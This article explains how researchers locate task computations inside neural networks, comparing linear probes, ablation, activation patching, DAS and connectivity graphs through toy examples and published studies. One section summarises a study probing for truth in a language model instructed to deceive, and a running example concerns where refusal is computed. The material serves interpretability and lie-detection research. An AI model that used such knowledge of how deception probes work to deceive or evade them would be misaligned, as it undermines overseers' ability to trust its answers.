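# Finding where a neural network implements a task: reading its structure compared with probing and intervention

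## What it means to locate a task in a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple computations. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody decides in advance what each part should do, so a trained network comes with no description of what its parts do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to produce one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Much of the work involves finding which part of a network does a given job.

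Researchers can start with the task, picking a quantity or a behaviour and searching the network for the parts related to it. They can also start with the network, dividing it up by its weights or its activity and then asking what each part does. Results from the two approaches are hard to compare, partly because "the task happens here" can mean several different things.

### Units, layers and the residual stream

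The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its incoming numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes its inputs from earlier layers. The weights stay the same once training ends, but a unit's output, called its activation, changes with the network's input.

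Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token's position, the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from this vector and add to it. An attention head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions, and copies over a mixture of information from those positions. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a block of ordinary units that works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what follows from all this adding. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer *L* is a plain sum:

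*h*_L = *h*_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for *k* from 1 to *L*

Here *h*_0 is the token's vector, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in each layer. A researcher can therefore isolate one component's contribution and remove it. But the later terms depend on the earlier ones, so removing a head in layer 3 also changes what layer 4 computes.

### One unit, several features

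Locating a task is harder because many units respond to several unrelated features, meaning recognisable properties of the input such as "this text is French". One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks trained to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When the features became sparse, meaning each was rarely active, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

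The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one dimension. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) let each feature independently be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and store the pair as *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. *h* is positive when only the first feature is on and negative when only the second is on. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and *h* is 0, just as it is when both are off. A readout that uses ReLUs recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, which is about 95 per cent at *p* = 0.05. The best linear readout recovers exactly half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear method therefore does not show that the information is missing.

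It is unsettled how much of this carries over to large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. A unit that responds to two features is weak evidence of superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the units' axes, so that each unit responds to both features although their directions do not overlap. In the residual stream, individual coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out for word embeddings that one can apply an invertible linear map to the vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and have an identical model with different coordinates. The part of a network that does a task may well be a direction or a group of units.

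### Four claims about location

Saying that a task happens in one part of a network can mean that the part contains the relevant information, that the output depends on it, that it is strongly connected to some other part, or that it carries out a particular step of the algorithm. A toy network small enough to check by hand shows how one of these claims can be true of a part while another is false.

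The network returns the larger of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. It computes this as *x*₂ + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is the second number plus any amount by which the first exceeds it. A carrying unit holds *x*₂ + 1, and an offset unit holds a constant 1, which the output subtracts. A difference unit and a spare unit both hold ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Another unit, in a second layer, holds ReLU(spare − difference), which is zero in normal running and replaces the missing value if the difference unit goes to zero. Two more units don't affect the output: a sum unit with zero weight to the output, and a silent unit with a huge weight to the output but a bias so negative that it never switches on. The output is the weighted sum of all these units.

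| Unit | Activation | Share of the answer's variance that a linear probe recovers | Effect of setting the unit to zero | Weight to the output | Role in comparing the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 3/4 | none | 0 | none |
| Offset | always 1 | 0 | every answer is 1 too high | −1 | none |
| Silent | always 0 | 0 | none | 100 | none |
| Difference | ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 1/16 | none | 1 | does the comparison |

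A linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations, gives its best result on the sum unit, which has no route to the output. Ablation, here setting a unit to zero, picks out a constant unit. The largest weight belongs to a unit that never does anything. The comparison happens in the difference unit (and its spare), but the difference unit scores poorly on all three measures. A probe trained to predict the difference would read it perfectly from that unit, but only someone who already suspected the algorithm would think to train one.

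Even dependence on a unit is relative to the intervention. In activation patching, the researcher doesn't zero a unit but replaces its activation with the one from a run on another pair of numbers. Patching the offset unit has no effect, since its value is the same in every run, but patching the difference unit raises the output whenever the imported difference is larger than the original.

Trained networks show milder versions of the gaps in this contrived toy example. A linear probe can read many functions of the input from a network with random weights, which has learned no task. Shi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on units that detect French text in the Pythia language models. Ablating one such unit raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters,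 the loss rose by only 0.2 per cent, so that model hardly depends on its French-detecting unit.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's three rungs of causal questions. Associational questions are about whether two things go together, interventional questions are about whether changing one changes the other, and counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. The paper's running example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions.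 This does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other routes might serve equally well, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. The counterfactual question is which change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it complied with.

Claims of presence are on the lowest rung, and claims of dependence are on the middle one. Connection strength has no place on the ladder because it is a property of the weights and doesn't involve behaviour on any input. The claim that a part carries out a step is the most demanding. A workable standard for it is what Shi and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, which requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. In the toy network, the account "these two units hold the excess of *x*₁ over *x*₂" correctly predicts that adding 0.1 to both will raise the output by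 0.1.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. That count is uncertain because it depends on ranking verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" by the strength of the claim they imply, and a paper's authors may have meant them loosely.

### How much the researcher must know beforehand

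The methods also differ in how much of the answer the researcher must guess in advance. Linear probes require the most guessing because they need a label for the chosen quantity on every input, so a researcher has to think of birth years, for example, before a probe can find them. Activation patching does not require a list of intermediate quantities, but it needs pairs of inputs that differ in the relevant respect and a score for the behaviour.

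Explaining one output on one prompt requires less. Barez and colleagues distinguish this query-level search from the search for a capability, where a researcher first assembles a dataset of inputs that exercise it. Query-level methods trace how features combine to produce a single next token, and the features usually come from a dictionary that another network learned from unlabelled text. Learning the dictionary requires even less, since no task has to be specified. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions so that any activation can be rebuilt from a few of them. The methods that require the least use only the weights, for example by clustering units according to the weights between them.

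This is a scale, and few methods have an exact place on it. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on a grammatical task in the language model GPT-2 small, for which earlier work had established the relevant attributes. Sparse autoencoders trained on unlabelled text from that task came close to a dictionary built by hand from the known attributes, while those trained on general text did worse on every test. The general ones also received less tuning, which may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that knowledge of the task can enter through the choice of text as well as through labels. Methods that split weights into components often fall in between too, because they need inputs to find components that only a few inputs use.

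A researcher who starts from the network may find a division nobody had thought of, but must still name the clusters of units and do most of the testing. A cluster can be named only after someone tests it against a task. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that unsupervised methods move supervision to the interpretation stage.

### Three graphs of one network

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem earlier, and they distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activity of two systems, and effective connectivity is the influence that one system exerts over the other. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) give these standard definitions of functional and effective connectivity in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*. *A Path Already Walked* (2026),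 a position paper that reports no experiments, applies the distinction to transformers. In that paper, the structural graph consists of weights, the functional graph consists of correlations between activations, and the effective graph consists of the effects of interventions or a proxy for them.

The toy network's structural, functional and effective graphs differ. Its structural graph has a heavy edge from the silent unit to the output. Its functional graph links the sum unit to the output, with a correlation of about 0.87. Its effective graph, built by zeroing units, has an edge to the output from the offset unit but none from the silent or sum unit. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* (2009) says that anatomical connectivity in the brain "constrains but does not determine" effective connectivity, and the same is true of wiring in the toy network. The sum unit cannot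 affect the output because no path leads there, while the silent unit has a path to the output but does not affect it.

Artificial networks have one great advantage here. Neuroscientists often have to infer effective connectivity by fitting a model of hidden neural states to their recordings, whereas anyone with access to a network's weights can change an activation and watch the output. Doing so for every pair of parts is expensive, so *A Path Already Walked* offers a cheaper proxy based on derivatives:

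EC(A→B) = average over prompts of ‖∂*b*/∂*a*‖²

Here *a* and *b* are the activations of parts A and B, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries in the table of derivatives. This sum measures sensitivity to very small changes. Patching makes large changes, so its results can differ from this measure where a ReLU switches on or off between the original and patched values.

The three graphs can also change separately. Further training may alter a model's behaviour while barely changing most of its weights. Comparing structural graphs could then miss a change that would show up in the functional or effective graph.

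### Nodes, edges and a null model

After choosing one of the three kinds, an analyst still has to define the graph's nodes and edges. The nodes might be units, attention heads, whole layers or learned features. For edges based on weights, the analyst must also decide how to handle signs. Most graph measures require positive numbers, so analysts often take absolute values. Two large weights of opposite sign from units that always fire together then count as two strong connections, even if their effects cancel out. The sizes of weights are also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 changes the structural graph but not the function the network computes.

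*Edges in brain networks* (Faskowitz, Betzel and Sporns, 2022) warns against tracing paths through correlation graphs, because a correlation mixes direct and indirect links, and a chain of correlations may not be a route that any signal takes. These graphs also connect nearly every pair of nodes, so analysts drop the edges below a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the main finding.

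Then there is the question of what to compare the result with. Take modularity, a common score for how well a graph divides into groups:

*Q* = (1/2*m*) Σ (*A*_ij − *k*_i *k*_j / 2*m*), summed over pairs *i*, *j* in the same group

*A*_ij is the strength of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, *k*_i is the total strength of node *i*'s edges, and *m* is the total edge strength in the graph. The subtracted term is a null model, the edge strength expected if connections were placed at random while each node kept its total. But in a plain layered network, connections run only between neighbouring layers, so with enough layers, grouping neighbouring layers together can give a positive *Q* even if the network is untrained and its weights are random. Distance causes the same difficulty in brains. Faskowitz and colleagues note that networks under strong spatial constraints readily form modules, which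 makes it hard to tell true modules from by-products of the layout.

*A Path Already Walked* therefore asks researchers to provide what it calls a graph contract, which states the nodes, the rule that turns effects into edges, the set of prompts, the null model, and the behaviour the graph should predict. In its worked example, the nodes are attention heads, the edges are patching effects, and the null model preserves layer order and the density of connections between layers. A claim about the graph fails if the measured structure is no greater than in the null model, or if it predicts the effects of new patches no better than a simple count of components.

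## Linear probes for belief states and birth years

To find a quantity in a network with a linear probe, a researcher labels a set of inputs with the quantity's value, runs them through the network and records the activations at every layer. The researcher then fits a separate linear model to each layer's activations to predict the labels, and scores it on held-out inputs. The scores show how accurately the quantity can be predicted at each layer, but a rise or peak in accuracy doesn't necessarily show where the network computes the quantity.

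Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the procedure for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 per cent of held-out images. The error fell at almost every one of the network's 16 blocks and reached 31 per cent at the last.

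Each block computes its activations from the previous block's, so later blocks cannot hold more information about the photograph than earlier ones (the data processing inequality), but they can change its form. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes a corresponding mistake that neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", which is to credit the retina with recognising objects because a powerful enough decoder could identify them from its activity. A linear probe tests only whether a weighted sum of activations is enough to read out the information. Even random weights can make information easier to read out this way. In a small untrained digit classifier, Alain and Bengio's probe error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent across the layers, mostly at the first ReLU.

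In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied the procedure to Meta's Llama-2 language models. They ran the names of places and historical figures through the models and fitted probes to predict the places' coordinates and the figures' years of death. The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes a little past the midpoint of the largest model explained 91 per cent of the variance in world coordinates and about 84 per cent of the variance in years of death.

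A probe could also score well on a model that represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn each country's latitude from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore held out whole countries from the probe's training data. Their error measure, on which guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe still placed those countries far better than chance, but it had evidently learned some geography from its labels.

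### What the probe learns by itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a general check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe must assign each word one of 45 tags. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

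Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. On its first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2 per cent of words correctly and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, which uses random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 per cent on the real tags and 92.8 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

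Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech. If so, the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is no reason to conclude that part-of-speech information is located there.

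Researchers still use the check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies it layer by layer to small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. It reports that control probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 per cent baseline while the real probes were almost perfect, which shows that the real probes had not simply memorised their labels.

Control tasks do not test whether the network uses the information a probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found that probe accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

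### Two networks where the right answer is known

A mismatch like this could mean that the network has no usable direction for the property, or that the probe picked the wrong one. To separate these possibilities, *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses two networks whose correct output after a change to the property is known.

The first is a small transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov process, a generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. This one, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and the new state emits its own symbol with probability 0.85. Someone who sees only the symbols can do no better than to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule:

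new belief in state *j* ∝ (Σ_i *b*_i *T*_ij) × *E*_j(symbol)

Here *b*_i is the old belief in state *i*, *T*_ij is the chance of moving from *i* to *j*, and *E*_j is the chance that state *j* emits the observed symbol. An observer who starts with equal beliefs and sees the first state's symbol then has beliefs of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second state's symbol follows, the beliefs become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

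In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream only to predict the next symbol. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and a linear map from the final residual stream reproduced this fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. They said they had not tested whether the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions.

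The second network is Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and recorded the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8. The next token is the decade digit, so they summarised the model's answer as an expected digit between 0 and 9. To test a direction, they ran the model on one person's prompt and replaced the coordinate along that direction with another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its answer should move to the other person's decade.

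They chose birth years because a usable direction was already known. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had pushed activations along fitted directions and found that the stated years changed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 correctly gave Karl Popper's birth year as 1902, and increasing pushes along one direction changed its answer to 1929, 1957 and 1968. The regression had found that direction fifth of six, but pushing along it changed the years more steadily than pushing along the first.

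The directions were not very specific to birth years, though. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pushing activations along the direction for one numeric property had an average rank correlation of 0.65 with answers about that property and 0.53 with answers about others. The directions may partly represent numerical size in general.

### Three ways to fit a direction

*Pretty Linear Liars* compares three fitting methods on the same activations. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. Ridge regression minimises the same sum plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a weight is large only if that improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. Neither method considers what the network does with the activations.

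Distributed alignment search (DAS) fits directions to the outcomes of interventions. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables. They rotate the activation vector onto new axes, replace its values on some of those axes with the values from another input, rotate it back and run the rest of the network. The output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap is made to the corresponding variable. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to improve the match, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

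A tiny network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the units add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and a researcher patches in the first unit's value from a run on 1 and 1. If that unit held the first input, the answer would become "true". But the sum is only about 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher first rotates the axes back by 20 degrees, the same swap changes only the first input, and the network correctly answers "true".

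DAS can also find directions in a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues ran it on random networks that performed at chance on a task about equal and unequal pairs. It failed on small networks, but its success rate rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. The directions DAS finds are a useful comparison for a probe, but they do not prove what the network computes.

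### The weight on one direction

The difference between OLS and ridge comes down to a short formula. Take the principal components of the activations, a set of perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated across the dataset. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the regression splits into a separate problem for each direction. Let *z*_j be the coordinate of example *j* along one direction and *f*_j its target, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight *w* minimises

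Σ (*w z*_j − *f*_j)² + λ*w*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *w*(Σ *z*_j² + λ) = Σ *z*_j *f*_j. Dividing both sums by the number of examples, *n*, turns them into a variance and a covariance:

*w* = covariance / (variance + λ/*n*)

OLS is the case λ = 0. Suppose the network does not use a direction, and the direction's true covariance with the target is zero. In a finite sample, the measured covariance will still differ from zero by chance, typically by the direction's standard deviation times the target's, divided by √*n*. With 8,000 examples, a target deviation of 1 and a direction deviation of 0.01, this difference is about 0.00011. The direction's variance is smaller, at 0.0001, so OLS gives the direction a weight of about 1.12. Setting λ = 10,000 adds 1.25 to the divisor, and the weight falls to about 0.00009.

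For comparison, the table also includes an invented direction that the network does use, with a deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | OLS weight | Ridge weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The OLS probe points mostly along the unused direction. This hardly affects its predictions, since a weight of 1.12 on a coordinate that varies by 0.01 changes them by only about 0.01. But it makes the intervention fail, because swapping two people's coordinates along the OLS direction transfers only about 5 per cent of their difference on the used direction. The same swap along the ridge direction transfers nearly all of it.

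Thousands of unused directions do affect the predictions. Each one lets OLS explain about 1/8,000 of the target's variance in the fitting data by chance, however little the direction varies. With 4,000 such directions, OLS would explain about half the variance of a target unrelated to the activations.

### Accurate probes that do not steer

In the table of results, probe loss is the squared error in predicting the quantity, and intervention loss is the squared error in the network's output after the intervention. The ridge probes shown are those with the lowest intervention loss among about a dozen penalties. DAS has a probe loss because Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted a linear readout to its directions afterwards.

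| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

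In both networks, the OLS probe gives the most accurate predictions but is the worst for steering. On the small transformer, its intervention loss is about 110 times that of ridge. On Llama, its intervention loss is 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

The ridge probes had an advantage here because the reported penalty was chosen by intervention loss. The main results also have no split between training and test data, so the scores for ridge and DAS are probably somewhat better than they would be on held-out data. But each candidate ridge probe was fit only to the labels, and choosing among a dozen cannot easily explain an angle of 26 degrees to the DAS direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

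Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues used a separate 80/20 split to check whether an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem with the OLS probes. It would have on Llama, where the OLS loss rose from 0.05 on the fitting data to 0.38 on the held-out data, while the ridge loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, OLS had the lower held-out loss, 0.00043 against 0.0049 for ridge, but still had almost no effect on the output. Someone choosing between these two probes by held-out accuracy, the usual criterion and the one Gurnee and Tegmark used to set their penalty, would have wrongly chosen OLS.

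Sampling noise cannot fully explain the problem in the small transformer, because the main dataset contains every sequence of one to eight symbols, weighted by its probability. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for over 91 per cent of the OLS probe's squared weight. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues do not determine the source of this direction's covariance. Such a small variation may be mostly rounding error. If so, even a very light penalty would remove the worst of the problem.

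The OLS probe on Llama spreads its weight much more widely, so directions that are useless individually could in principle combine into a useful one. The researchers tested this by running DAS on the 100 components with the most OLS weight, and it found no combination that changed the answer. Ridge put little weight on Llama's top component, even though that component has about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so ridge doesn't simply select the directions that vary most.

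Even the best directions give only partial control over Llama. An intervention loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without intervention. The results justify trying a penalty and testing the probe by intervention, but they come from one language model and one attribute. In addition, the formula is for regression on continuous quantities, while most probes in practice are classifiers.

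### A truth probe split into features

A related problem arises when researchers try to identify which features a classifier probe relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model answers "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. Given one true and one false statement, the probe ranks the true one higher 98 per cent of the time.

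Removing the whole probe direction from layer 20 flipped 18.1 per cent of the model's answers, so the direction affects the output. Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at that layer into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

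Next, the researchers removed features in groups of 16. Removing the 16 most closely aligned with the probe flipped 6.1 per cent of answers, compared with 0.8 per cent for a random 16. Removing features that ranked high on both alignment and sensitivity flipped 12.1 per cent, although it changed the probe's reading less than a third as much as removing the most aligned features did. This comparison favours the features high on both rankings, since they were chosen partly for their influence on the answer. But sensitivity alone was a poor guide, as removing the features that ranked highest on it flipped only 5.4 per cent.

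The most effective group of features flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues found this group without looking at the model's answers, by selecting the features that contribute most to the probe's output when their activations are taken into account. Ranking features by alignment alone can mislead, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. Judging importance from the weights of an OLS probe has a similar problem, because a coordinate with a large weight may barely vary.

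The penalty also affected which features a logistic-regression probe relied on for the same task, even though accuracy barely changed. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every penalty tried, but the 30 features with the most weight under the strongest penalty had almost no overlap with the 30 under no penalty. The study covers one model and mainly one layer. Removing the shared features mostly turned "True" into "False", so the study does not show that those features carry out the deception.

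### What an accuracy curve says about location

Plotting probe accuracy by layer shows where a quantity becomes linearly readable at the chosen token. If a selective probe is at chance in layer 4 and accurate in layer 8, then some component between them either made the information linearly readable or copied it from another token. This narrows the search for the components responsible.

The layer where probe accuracy peaks is a poor guide to where the network uses the quantity. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model had to infer a conversation partner's level of expertise. Probes read this level best at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Interventions began to change the output only near layer 36, where probes found little. The paper's dataset is small, so the exact layers are less certain than the gap between them.

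Probe accuracy can also be flat across layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, that was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, although the effect of interventions was by far most concentrated around layer 5. Flat stretches are unsurprising, since information can stay in the residual stream long after the model last uses it.

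Probing one layer at a time can miss information spread over several layers. Shai and colleagues trained another transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit indicating whether they differ. A linear probe could not recover the belief states well from any single layer, but it could from the concatenated activations of all the layers.

Intervening at each layer shows where the output depends on the quantity, but not where the network computes it. For example, Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer hurts performance even if the network does not process parts of speech until several layers later, because the information has to pass through the early layer. The birth-year interventions worked best at layer 8 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, which is evidence that birth-year information passes through the name's last token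 at that depth. Finding what wrote it there and what reads it afterwards requires tests of individual components. In some networks, including one that counts objects in images, probing and patching do not even identify the same activations to start from.

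## An object-counting network where probing and patching disagree

Activation patching tests whether a network's answer depends on a particular activation. It starts from two contrasting inputs, one clean and one corrupted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome" and "Paris".

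The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one activation with its stored clean value and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", it depends on that activation. Repeating this last run for every layer and position shows which activations affect the answer.

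The usual score is the logit difference (LD), here the model's raw score for "Rome" minus its raw score for "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Logit differences suit transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Probabilities change less evenly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

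### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers also do the reverse, called noising, in which they put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary to keep the answer.

The two directions can pick out different parts of the same network. Suppose components A and B feed a component C, which alone determines the answer. A and B are both on in the clean run and both off in the corrupted run.

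| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | no effect, because B is still off | answer restored |
| Break A in the clean run | answer lost | no effect, because B is still on |

The same holds for B. A researcher who only restores will therefore miss both inputs to an AND, and one who only breaks will miss both inputs to an OR, but both will find C.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and checked it on GPT-2 small. They sorted connections by which direction had found them, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one supposed OR connection hardly changed the output, while removing one supposed AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR connections came almost entirely from components that do the same job, which suggests that these components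 are interchangeable, much like the backup components that can hide the effect of an ablation.

Restoring also favours late components. A late activation from the clean run already includes the results of earlier steps, so restoring it alone can recover the answer without showing where the network computed that answer.

### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the results depend on the experimental setup, including how the input is corrupted. In GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of MLP layers while the model recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's name, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak was much weaker. Across the settings they tried, the peak with noise was two to five times as high.

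Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-2 small, they examined attention heads that copy one of two names from earlier in a sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name 58 per cent of their attention. With noise, the correct name got 26 per cent and the other name 21 per cent. When the names were swapped instead, the heads kept their normal attention pattern, with the two names exchanging roles. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping where possible.

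Patching results also depend on the score used. One head in GPT-2 small makes the correct name less likely, but patching scored by probability failed to detect it. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 cutoff for counting as important. Scoring by logit difference, which has no such floor, did reveal the head. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery. They advise checking the two logits separately.

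The number of layers patched together can also affect the result. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. An effect found this way is an effect of the whole group, and Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

### A network that counts squares and rectangles

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied both patching and probing to a vision transformer, a transformer that takes images as input. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image into square tiles and turns each tile into a vector, which it treats as a token. It also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any tile. Attention heads can read from every position, not only earlier ones, and the final classifier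 reads only the class token.

Huang and Chang took a 12-layer vision transformer trained on photographs and trained it further to count from 1 to 10 black objects. Each object was a square that filled one tile or a rectangle that filled three. They made 100 images for each count and used three-quarters of them for training. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training and test images.

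In Huang and Chang's main example, the clean image contains a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image contains only the square. The network answers 2 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. They patched one layer at a time and scored the result by the logit for 2 minus the logit for 1.

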